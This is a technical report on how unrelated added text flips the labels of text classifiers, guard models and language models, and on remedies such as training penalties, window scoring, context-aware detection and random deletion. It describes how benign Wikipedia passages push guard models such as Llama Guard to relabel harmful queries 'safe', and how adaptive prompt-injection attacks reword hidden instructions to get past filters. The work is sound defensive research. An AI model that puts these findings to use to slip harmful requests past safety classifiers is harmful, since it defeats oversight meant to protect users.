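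This measure can reveal a weakness before any label changes. If a footer typically removes 80% of the margin, a slightly longer one may flip many labels. The flip rate also depends on the margins in the test set. If added text lowers every score by 0.5, it flips the label of every positive text with a margin of 0.5 or less. Those texts might make up 5% of the positives in one test set and 30% in another.

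In the worked example, the false negative rate rises from 10% to 17.5% and the false positive rate from 4% to 5.5%. Three of the 24 flips corrected errors, two of them false alarms and one a missed complaint.

The threshold has to stay fixed because choosing a new one for the texts with additions could hide the damage. AUROC can also hide it, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a footer lowered every score by 0.5, the AUROC would stay the same, but the classifier in use would miss more complaints.

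## How often labels change in tests

Most published counts of label flips come from models that do not pool token vectors. Fine-tuned encoders are the closest match to a pooled classifier, but few studies have tested them with added text, and the main ones date from 2018 to 2020. Guard models produce the same kind of yes-or-no label as a pooled classifier, but they generate it as text. General language models handle questions of every kind, so their flip rates are the least relevant to a pooled classifier.

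### Encoder classifiers

Natural language inference means deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested six classifiers in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by adding statements that are always true. Joining such a statement to a sentence with "and" does not affect whether the sentence is true, so the correct label stays the same.

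"Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" describes three altered versions of the development set of MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The first adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, the second adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, and the third adds "and true is true" five times to each premise. Three annotators labelled altered pairs. They agreed with the original label on 91% of the pairs from the first version and 85% of those from the third, similar to the agreement on unaltered pairs.

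The six classifiers were older than transformers. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) repeated the tests with fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The table gives accuracy for two of the older classifiers and the three transformers. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Classifier | Unaltered | "True is true" in hypothesis | "False is not true" in hypothesis | "True is true" five times in premise |
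|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, mean pooling | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Recurrent network, max pooling | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% |

Neither study counted label changes, but a fall in accuracy gives a minimum for them. Adding four words after the hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, so at least 25.7% of its predicted labels changed. The true rate is higher if some wrong labels became right or changed to another wrong label.

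With the long premise, the mean-pooled network lost 22.7 points and the max-pooled network lost 11.6. Dilution would explain the larger loss with mean pooling, but the max-pooled network lost slightly more with the short addition to the hypothesis. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about pooling.

The longer premise had little effect on the transformers. Aspillaga and colleagues then varied the number of repetitions from one to five. In XLNet, adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis reduced accuracy by about 20 points, but further repetitions brought it back almost to its original level. The other two models showed a similar pattern. Dilution would have reduced accuracy further with each repetition.

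The same added words also caused opposite errors in similar encoders. With "and true is true" added, most of BERT's errors were entailments labelled neutral, while most of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled entailment.

Part of the effect is specific to this task. Naik and colleagues argue that their classifiers treated words shared by the two sentences as a sign of entailment, and the added text lowered the proportion of shared words. A complaint detector doesn't compare two sentences, so it can't use this shortcut. But training data can create other shortcuts, and removing one may not remove the rest. When Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on examples with "and false is not true", its accuracy on the test with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. The retrained network scored only 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red".

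CheckList's test, which adds random web addresses and user names to tweets, is closer to everyday classification. Ribeiro and colleagues found that these additions changed BERT's prediction in 11.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 7.4%, about twice as often as swapping two neighbouring letters did (5.2% and 3.8%). Both encoders were trained on sentiment in film reviews, which may have made them less reliable on tweets about airlines.

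No paired test from 2025 or 2026 appears to add unrelated text to the inputs of a fine-tuned encoder, or of a head on frozen embeddings, and report how often the label changes. Some recent work comes close. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that coherent text around an instruction lowered one prompt-injection detector's score, that meaningless padding of the same length raised it, and that another detector's score barely changed.

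*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares a hate-speech classifier that received background text from a language model with one that received only the post. The classifier with background text missed 158 hateful posts (3.6% of the test set) that the post-only classifier caught. Many of these posts were explicitly hateful and came with long background text. The 3.6% figure does not measure how often irrelevant text changes a label, because the background text was meant to help and the two classifiers are different.

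### Flips without any change to the text

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, count label flips in encoders when the text stays the same but the software runs the classifier differently. They trained 180 classifiers with the BERT or GPT-2 design and kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing. Repeating a prediction under identical conditions gave exactly the same scores, and changing the batch size at full numerical precision changed no labels, so a flip test has no noise under these conditions. At reduced precision, changing the batch size moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from one class to another.

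Changing the amount of padding had a larger effect, but only on the GPT-2 classifiers, which changed about one in five labels. The BERT classifiers, which had padding after the text, kept every label. The GPT-2 software put padding before the text and counted it when numbering the tokens, so more padding gave every real token a later position and a different position vector. The effect disappeared when the researchers numbered only the real tokens.

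A prefix of real text also shifts positions, so it might flip some labels in models with learned position vectors, regardless of its content. Qwen3, which uses rotary encoding, kept all its labels even with padding in front. Padding could also distort paired tests, because a longer input can change the padding of its whole batch. If positions are not numbered correctly, an experimenter could mistake a padding effect for an effect of the added text.

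### Guard models with Wikipedia passages

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guard model that checks the whole prompt then classifies a short question together with a large amount of ordinary text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the added passages change the guard model's verdict.

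The tests covered Meta's guard models Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were instructed to act as guards. The original texts were 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, a search program selected five benign passages of at least 1,000 characters from English Wikipedia, which came before the query in the prompt. Each guard labelled the query with and without the passages, with sampling randomness turned off.

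On average, 10.9% of the labels flipped, with a range from 3% to 24% across the five models. Every query was harmful, so "unsafe" was always the correct label, and 72% of the flips were from "unsafe" to "safe". The false negative rate, which is the share of harmful queries labeled "safe", rose by 7.3 points on average. Llama Guard 4 had the most flips, about nine in ten of them from "unsafe" to "safe", and its false negative rate rose by roughly 19 points.

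Guards can also check a chatbot's answer. She et al. collected 54,179 answers from eight language models and had each guard judge every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and passages. The label flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The researchers read 150 of these flips and judged that 64% had replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

Some models ranked differently for stability on queries than on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on queries but the least stable on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers. A model's flip rate therefore depends on the task, even when the added text is the same.

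### Number and relevance of the passages

She et al. tested one, three, five, eight and ten added passages. On queries, one passage was enough to cause most of the label flips. Llama Guard 4's flip rate rose the most with more passages, Llama Guard 2's rose slightly, and the other three models' rates changed little. On answers, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

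Adding more benign passages changed the direction of the flips more than their number. With one passage, 50.4% of Llama Guard 3's flips and 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's were from "unsafe" to "safe", so the two directions were nearly balanced. With ten passages, those shares rose to 75.1% and 94.7%.

Passages from random Wikipedia articles also caused flips. On queries, they caused fewer flips than relevant passages in Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4 and slightly more in Llama Guard 2. On answers, the flip rate was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower with random passages than with relevant ones in every model except GPT-oss-120B. Most of the effect therefore remained even when the passages were irrelevant. Using a different search program also reduced flips but did not eliminate them.

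She et al. repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that resemble harmful ones. About 14% of labels flipped. A third of these flips made a correct label wrong, and the rest corrected a false alarm. Adding the passages therefore had much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging a query, with more misses on harmful queries and fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the guards may associate informational text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

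They also tried two general remedies:

- **More reasoning.** At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B flipped about 0.5 points less often on queries and 1.5 points less often on answers. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases, so the researchers left it out.
- **A warning in the prompt.** An instruction to ignore the passages reduced flips in three of the five models on queries and in all five on answers. On queries, however, a larger share of the remaining flips undid correct labels in four of the five models.

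### What carries over from guard models

A guard model does not average token vectors. The prompt tells it to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and the model chooses each token by giving every entry in its vocabulary a score. If it writes the verdict immediately, the choice depends on the sign of

(u₁ − u₂)·hₙ

Here hₙ is the final vector of the last token in the prompt, and u₁ and u₂ are the model's output weights for the tokens that begin "unsafe" and "safe". This is the same calculation as last-token pooling with a linear head. GPT-oss models generate reasoning first, so their output label also depends on it.

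The flip formula for mean pooling therefore doesn't apply to guard models, and guard models' flip rates can't be used to estimate those of a mean-pooled encoder. Passages before the query can change a guard model's verdict only through attention. Attention has the same effect in classifiers with last-token pooling, and a similar one in any transformer classifier that reads the added and original text together. The shift towards "safe" may also occur in other classifiers whose negative training examples are mostly ordinary informational text.

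### Yes-or-no questions about images

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four language models that accept images. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a picture, with and without an unrelated Wikipedia passage after the question. Across four benchmarks, between 2.3% and 20.5% of the answers changed. On one benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B changed 9.0% of its answers while its accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

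The way the prompt introduced the passage could affect the output more than the passage itself. Qwen2-VL-7B's flip rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 42.0% when a sentence introduced the passage as a caption possibly related to the image, even though the passage was still irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues also recorded the margin m₀, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". With the passage, the new margin was close to a straight-line function of the old one:

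m₁ ≈ a·m₀ + b

For LLaVA on a test of whether objects appear in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The new margin is positive only if the old one was above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. According to the fitted line, a "yes" therefore stayed "yes" only if it was originally at least 6.7 times as probable as "no". In all four models, answers flipped most often when the original margin was small.

Dilution under mean pooling has the same form, with a as the original text's weight in the average. Wang and colleagues derive their formula from the attention weight that the passage takes from the original tokens, assuming that the original attention scores stay about the same and that the margin responds linearly. A slope below 1 would also appear if the passage just made the model less confident, so the fit alone doesn't prove that dilution is the cause. Checking whether the slope falls as the passage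 gets longer would be a stronger test.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, before questions from four benchmarks. The questions were multiple-choice in MMLU-Pro and GPQA and open in Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. They tested eight language models on up to 500 questions per benchmark, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

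Each model answered each question 20 times without pseudo-words and twice with each of ten different pseudo-word texts. For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with pseudo-words minus the share without. Instability is the average size of this change over all N questions, whatever its direction:

I = (1/N) · Σ|Δᵢ|

If one question goes from 90% correct to 50% and another from 50% to 90%, their average accuracy stays the same but instability is 40%. Worst-tail degradation measures only losses, as the average fall in accuracy on the 10% of questions where it fell most.

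Chance inflates both measures. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and the pseudo-words have no effect. With 20 answers in each condition, the shares of correct answers would still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Taking absolute values prevents these differences from cancelling, and selecting the worst tenth picks out the questions where chance had the worst effect.

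To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues drew repeated samples from the answers without pseudo-words and treated some of them as if they came from the other condition. Any instability or degradation in these simulated experiments is due to chance, so they subtracted the simulated averages from the measured values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 6.7% and the simulated average was 2.1%, which leaves 4.6%. As a second check, they used half the answers to select the worst questions and the other half to measure the degradation. The results were similar or somewhat higher.

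The following selection includes the highest value of each measure. All figures are in per cent or percentage points, after noise correction.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
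| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy changed by less than 4 points in 30 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change overall, but it fell by nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The most improved and most degraded tenths accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

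Instability differs from a flip rate because it averages over ten pseudo-word texts before taking the absolute value, so a text that helps on a question can cancel one that hurts. It also counts only changes between right and wrong answers. For a deterministic classifier and a single added text, instability would equal the rate of such changes, since every Δᵢ would be −1, 0 or 1.

### Which questions change

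The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Measurement noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into two random halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. A developer therefore can't find the fragile inputs of one classifier by testing a different model.

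The model's uncertainty predicted change better. Results tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.21. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding about small margins and with the arithmetic of a linear head. Uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt, and ambiguous wording predicted neither the size of the change nor its direction.

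Reasoning before answering made the models more stable. GPT-5.4's instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply when reasoning effort went from none to low, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce degradation further. Prompting GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. A pooled classifier can't reason first in this way because it computes its score in one pass.

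Post-training, the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant, often made models less stable when irrelevant text was added. On the MMLU benchmark with 1,000 tokens of added pseudo-words, worst-tail degradation was 24.5% for the base version of Gemma 4 12B and 40.7% for the assistant version. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 13.7% to 21.3%. In OLMo 3, a model with public checkpoints from every training stage, instability first appeared during pretraining and rose substantially when the model learned from example answers. Fine-tuning an encoder is a different procedure, but these results are a reason to repeat tests of added text after each round of training, even if accuracy has improved.

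### Length and dilution

In Zhang and colleagues' study, adding as few as ten tokens of pseudo-words caused measurable instability. In a plain average, ten tokens added to a 100-token question would get only 9% of the weight. Longer additions generally had larger effects, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped rising at 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000.

Dilution under mean pooling could explain the guard models' early plateau, but not why so few labels changed. One 200-token passage would reduce a 20-token query to 9% of the weight, and ten passages would reduce it to 1%, so most of the shift would come from the first passage. That shift would flip nearly every harmful query whose passages scored on the safe side. An "unsafe" label would survive one passage only if the query's average score were more than ten times as far from the threshold as the passage's. With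 five passages, about nine in ten labels stayed the same, so the query must influence the guards' output much more than its share of the tokens would allow under mean pooling.

If dilution is the cause, a longer text of the same kind should also push the same questions further in the same direction. For GPT-5.4, the changes from 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a correlation of 0.59 with those from 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those from 10,000 tokens. Different questions changed at different lengths. XLNet's recovery as the repetitions increased is equally hard to explain by dilution.

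Added length alone can still cause errors. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) keeps the number of harmful sentences in a prompt fixed and adds harmless ones. As the harmless text grew, language models found fewer of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The mean-pooled Gemini probe that missed almost every long positive prompt is a more extreme case.

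Added text therefore seems to have at least two effects. Almost any addition, however short, can change a few labels in either direction, and a long one can also push many labels the same way. Two Llama Guard models fit this pattern, with flips that were nearly balanced when one passage was added and mostly towards "safe" when ten were. A test could miss the scattered changes if it used only long filler, or understate the shift in one direction if it used only short filler.

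## Ways to reduce the sensitivity

Some remedies appear earlier in this report: rolling windows, training on long prompts and deferral for very long inputs; attention calibration for the bias towards early text; and warnings or extra reasoning for language models. The others change the training loss, divide the input before classifying it, classify many altered copies of it, or adjust the threshold.

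### Training with unrelated sentences

Maini and colleagues made recurrent networks more robust by training them on reviews surrounded by Wikipedia sentences. A more direct method is to compare a text's score with and without an addition, and to penalise the model for the difference. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this with three kinds of model:

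- a retriever, a BERT-sized embedding model with mean pooling that scores a passage by its similarity to a search query
- a reranker, which reads the query and the passage together and outputs a score
- a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers.

They inserted an unrelated sentence into training texts and added a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, S′ − S)²

Here S is the score of the original text, S′ is the score with the sentence inserted, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the sentence raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2, the penalty is 0.04w. If the score falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero.

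The test used new sentences of 30 to 300 characters from web passages and Wikipedia. The table shows how often inserting a sentence raised the score of a relevant passage or a good answer after each kind of training.

| Added to ordinary training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 10.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Small edits to characters and words | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
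| Token swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.0% |
| Small changes to the embeddings | 28.2% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Paraphrases | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.2% |

Training on inserted sentences was the only method that greatly reduced the sensitivity. After this training, average performance on the models' ordinary tasks stayed at 57.0 for the retriever and rose slightly for the other two.

The retriever probably improved less than the reranker because it encodes a passage without access to the query, so it cannot identify which sentence is irrelevant. A classifier performs the same task on every input, so it is closer to the reranker in this respect.

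These percentages count every increase in score, however small, and most increases would not carry a score across a threshold, so they are not flip rates. They also leave out decreases. In the ordinary retriever, 68.8% of the insertions lowered the score or left it unchanged, and dilution would lower the score of a relevant passage. The penalty doesn't prevent decreases. Training could reduce the penalty by lowering the score of every text that contains something irrelevant, which would make a complaint detector miss more complaints. A developer who wants stable labels in both directions could penalise (S′ − S)² instead. Tamber and colleagues used a two-sided penalty of this kind only for paraphrases.

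Each test added only one sentence, so the results may not apply to a long footer or several pages of quoted text. Variety in the training additions also matters, because the classifier that Naik and colleagues retrained on one added phrase did not become robust to another.

This method roughly doubles the number of texts the model processes in training but adds no computation when the model is used. It works best when the developer can retrain the encoder. If the encoder is frozen, only the head can learn to ignore the directions in which added text moves the pooled vector, and some of those directions may also carry evidence about the label. Using a larger model is not a substitute for this method. Tamber and colleagues tested a family of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that inserted sentences raised the score more often as the models got larger.

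An earlier method dealt only with length. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small encoder on pairs of short questions and then repeated each question 100 times. The similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. They attribute the rise to the classification token, which occurs only once however often the text repeats. Attention shifts from this token to the others, and the tokens that already dominated the text gain the most.

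Xiao and colleagues' remedy, LA(SER)3, trains the encoder to give a sentence and a repeated version of it similar vectors. The number of repetitions varies randomly between training examples. Over 14 search collections, a small model's average score rose from 0.126 to 0.182, compared with 0.152 when every sentence was doubled. The study measured search quality and did not count label changes. Repetition adds no unrelated content, and Gao and colleagues found that it changed embeddings less than varied text of the same length, so LA(SER)3 addresses the smaller part of the problem.

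### Scoring the parts separately

Instead of training a model to tolerate added text, the software can keep it away from the original text. It splits the input into parts, classifies each one as if it were a complete text, and takes the highest score:

S = max(S₁, S₂, …, S_K)

When parts of the input are encoded separately and the complaint has a part to itself, text in the other parts cannot lower the complaint's score. This holds for prefixes as well as suffixes, and in bidirectional as well as causal models, because tokens in different parts never attend to each other. Rolling-window pooling protects the score only against a suffix in a causal model, because other additions can change the original token vectors through attention. Separate encoding also prevents truncation if each part fits within the length limit.

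If a text is split into fixed blocks of 128 tokens, a prefix can shift a complaint so that it spans two blocks. Overlapping windows avoid this for passages that are short enough. If each window has w tokens and a new one starts every r tokens, any passage of up to w − r + 1 tokens lies inside at least one window. With w = 128 and r = 64, that covers passages of up to 65 tokens, and the model processes about twice as many tokens as it would without overlap.

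A window can still contain added text. In the earlier example, a 40-token message has an average score of 1.2, the added text averages −0.4, and mean pooling flips the label at the 120th added token. A 128-token window around the message contains only 88 added tokens. If the averages stay the same, the window's score is (48 − 35.2)/128 = 0.1 and the label stays positive, however long the whole input is.

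Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra token does when the maximum token score is used. A 900,000-token prompt would have about 14,000 of these windows. If each harmless window had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a false alarm would be almost certain. Averaging the window scores would reduce false alarms, but harmless windows would then dilute the score of a harmful one.

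Splitting also fails when the evidence is spread out. Suppose a customer writes, "The shop promised delivery on Monday. Today is Friday, and my doorstep is empty." Neither sentence is clearly a complaint on its own. A window that contains both solves the problem, but only if they are close together and not separated by, say, three pages of quoted correspondence. Splitting can also cause false positives. In "Please translate this for my homework: My parcel never arrived", the first half shows that the writer isn't complaining, so a classifier that reads only the second half will wrongly report a complaint.

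One compromise is to score the whole input as well as its parts and flag the input if any score is too high. This catches some complaints with scattered evidence, but it adds the whole-text classifier's false alarms to those from the parts, and it doesn't correct the homework error.

### Comparing a sentence with its context

Another approach is to score each sentence separately but give the classifier some information about the rest of the text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, use this approach against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or other document. Their detector, CAD, processes each sentence as follows:

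1. It encodes the sentence on its own.
2. It encodes the user's request followed by the whole document.
3. It encodes the same text again without the sentence, and subtracts this vector from the one in step 2.
4. It joins the vector from step 1 to the difference from step 3 and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to a small neural network.

If the network gives the sentence a score above 0.5, the software removes it before the agent reads the document. The encoder is a frozen copy of jina-v3, so the developer trains only the small network.

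Adding text elsewhere cannot change the vector from step 1, but it can weaken the difference from step 3. Under plain mean pooling, and ignoring attention between sentences, a sentence of k tokens in a text of N tokens produces the difference

(k/N) · (a − r)

Here a is the average vector of the sentence and r is the average vector of everything else. Adding a 20-token sentence moves the pooled average 5% of the way from r to a if the full text has 400 tokens, but only 0.25% if it has 8,000. Longer texts therefore dilute the sentence's effect on the pooled average, although they don't dilute a itself.

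Liu and colleagues tested CAD with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, and AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more complex. In the adaptive attacks, another language model repeatedly reworded the hidden instruction to get past the defence. The table includes PromptGuard 2, Meta's fine-tuned encoder, for comparison.

| Benchmark and filter | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful fixed attacks | Successful adaptive attacks |
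|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no filter | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| AgentDojo, CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| AgentDyn, no filter | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| AgentDyn, PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| AgentDyn, CAD | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

CAD stopped most attacks, but the agent also completed 8 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack, probably because CAD sometimes removed sentences the agent needed. The comparison with PromptGuard 2 doesn't isolate the benefit of scoring sentences separately, because the two filters also had different training data. A language model wrote CAD's training examples from samples of AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDyn is the fairer test, since many of its tools and tasks were new to CAD.

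Context mattered mainly on AgentDyn, the harder benchmark. When Liu and colleagues removed the surrounding sentences from CAD's input, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 36.7% to 16.7%. On AgentDojo, removing either the surrounding sentences or the user's request changed no measure by more than 6.6 points.

They also retrained the small network on paraphrases of the malicious examples or on slightly shifted versions of their vectors, with similar results. Training on a moderate amount of paraphrases reduced successful adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, and the agent completed 41.7% of tasks there, but with the same amount it completed only 3.3% of AgentDyn tasks. Small vector changes therefore helped against rewording, although they had done little against inserted sentences in the tests by Tamber and colleagues.

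All these figures measure what the agent did, not how often irrelevant text changes CAD's label for a sentence. Measuring that would require testing the same malicious sentence in documents of different lengths.

CAD needs 2n + 1 encodings for a document with n sentences, and n of them cover nearly the whole document. A 50-sentence page takes 101 encodings instead of one. In the tests, the average running time was 0.91 times that of the undefended agent on AgentDojo and 1.05 times on AgentDyn. The times were similar, probably because the agent's own language model accounted for most of the running time. The encodings would add proportionally much more time to a stand-alone email filter. CAD also removes a whole sentence even if only half of it is malicious.

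### Separating text by source

Software often has a record of where the added text begins. A chatbot that looks up Wikipedia passages can separate them from the user's words because it added the passages itself. An email program usually has a record of which signature it attached.

In such cases, the simplest solution is to classify the user's message alone. A guard that reads only the query gives the same label whatever passages the search returns, which prevents the label flips that She and colleagues found on queries. However, it cannot detect when a document changes the meaning of the request. "Follow the steps in the attached file" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the file. A safer system would therefore check the message and the documents separately, then use another check for requests that depend on a document.

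The results for CAD support keeping both sources available, since knowing what the user asked for helps to distinguish a suspicious sentence from a useful one. Without the user's request, CAD let through 7.9% of the fixed attacks on AgentDyn instead of 3.5%, and the agent completed 28.3% of attack-free tasks instead of 36.7%.

Marking the sources inside one prompt is less reliable. Liu and colleagues also tested Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the language model can recognise it. Fixed attacks still succeeded in 52.6% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 59.6% without a defence. This result is for an agent that follows instructions, but a pooled classifier has a similar limitation because mean pooling still gives the marked tokens full weight.

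A developer who controls the pooling step can remove that weight by setting the pooling mask mᵢ to 0 for every quoted token, as is normally done for padding. In a causal model, a quoted suffix then has no effect on the score. In the parcel example, the four message tokens keep their average of 1.0 however long the footer is. A quoted prefix, or any quoted text in a bidirectional model, can still change the message's vectors through attention. This may be useful because the message keeps some of its context. Customers of a hosted embedding service cannot change the mask, so they have to submit the sources separately.

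These methods require knowing where each passage came from. Email programs usually mark quoted replies, but a paragraph that a customer copied from a website has no such marking. The software could try to detect copied passages, but if it mistook the customer's own complaint for a quotation, it would discard the text that should decide the label. A filter that always ignored quoted text would also miss anything harmful inside it.

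### Random deletion and a vote

Random deletion can guarantee that a small number of added words will not change the label, whatever the words are and whichever classifier it uses. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, introduced the method for detecting malicious programs, where it deletes bytes. For text, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the input. In each copy, delete every word independently with the same probability p, such as 90%.
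2. Classify each copy.
3. Choose the label that gets the most votes.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose a share μ of all possible copies would vote "positive", and someone then adds m words. The chance that deletion removes all m of them from a copy is p^m. When this happens, the copy has the same distribution as a copy of the original text, so it votes "positive" with probability μ. Even if every other copy votes "negative", the new positive share is at least

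p^m · μ

With two classes, the label stays positive as long as more than half the votes are positive. If the original vote was unanimous and each word is deleted with probability 0.9, this is guaranteed for up to six added words, because the chance that all the added words are deleted is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 for six words and 0.9⁷ = 0.48 for seven. Raising the deletion rate to 99% extends the limit to 68 words, but leaves only about one word in a hundred in the classifier's input.

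The software estimates the share of votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, usually 95%. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on thinned copies. Its guarantees cover any mixture of added, removed and replaced words.

| Texts | Average length | Deletion rate | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with deletion | Median guarantee |
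|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam and other email | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news | 270 words | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Satirical news | 385 words | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

Film reviews and emails have almost the same length and deletion rate, but the guarantees for reviews are smaller because the votes on them are less unanimous. With two classes and 90% deletion, the winning class needs about 69% of the votes to guarantee that up to two word edits of any kind won't change the output, and about 97% to guarantee the same for up to six.

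These guarantees cover far less text than is ordinarily added. A legal footer can easily have 100 words, and the Wikipedia passages that She et al. added had at least 1,000 characters each. Covering a 100-word footer would require a deletion rate of at least 99.3%, which would reduce an average email in the table to fewer than two words.

No choice of deletion rate avoids this conflict. At high deletion rates, the largest possible guarantee is about 0.69/(1 − p) words, and a text of n words keeps k = n(1 − p) words on average. Combining the two gives

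m ≈ 0.69 · n/k

If a classifier needs about ten words to recognise a complaint, the guarantee cannot exceed 7% of the length of the text. The problem is worse for short messages. At 90% deletion, all four words of "My parcel never arrived" disappear from 66% of the copies, so most of the votes come from empty texts.

Beyond the guaranteed limit, deletion offers no general protection against dilution because it removes, on average, the same proportion of the original and added text. Deleting 90% of the words from a 40-word message with a 120-word footer leaves an average of four message words and 12 footer words, so the footer still makes up three-quarters of the text.

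Changing the number of votes required can extend the guarantee for one class at the expense of the other. If a text counts as positive when at least a tenth of its copies vote "positive", a text whose copies all vote positive can tolerate 21 added words at 90% deletion. The guarantee for harmless texts then disappears, because a single added word survives in a tenth of the copies and could turn all of those copies positive. In their malware study, Huang and colleagues used this trade-off to raise the median guarantee for malicious files from 137 bytes, only about 0.06% of a file's length, to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

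A fixed deletion rate also suits some text lengths better than others. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so the number left stays roughly constant. This makes the proof harder, because adding words also changes the deletion rate. Over four datasets, the average guarantee grew by more than 50%. On Yelp reviews it was still only about one word, up from 0.75, and accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary RoBERTa.

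The method takes a lot of computation. These text experiments used 1,000 copies for each prediction and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. At 90% deletion, the 1,000 copies contain about 100 times as many words as the original. The random vote can also give a borderline text different labels on different runs, which adds noise to a flip test. The method is therefore better suited to small deliberate edits than to footers and quoted emails.

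### Thresholds that depend on length

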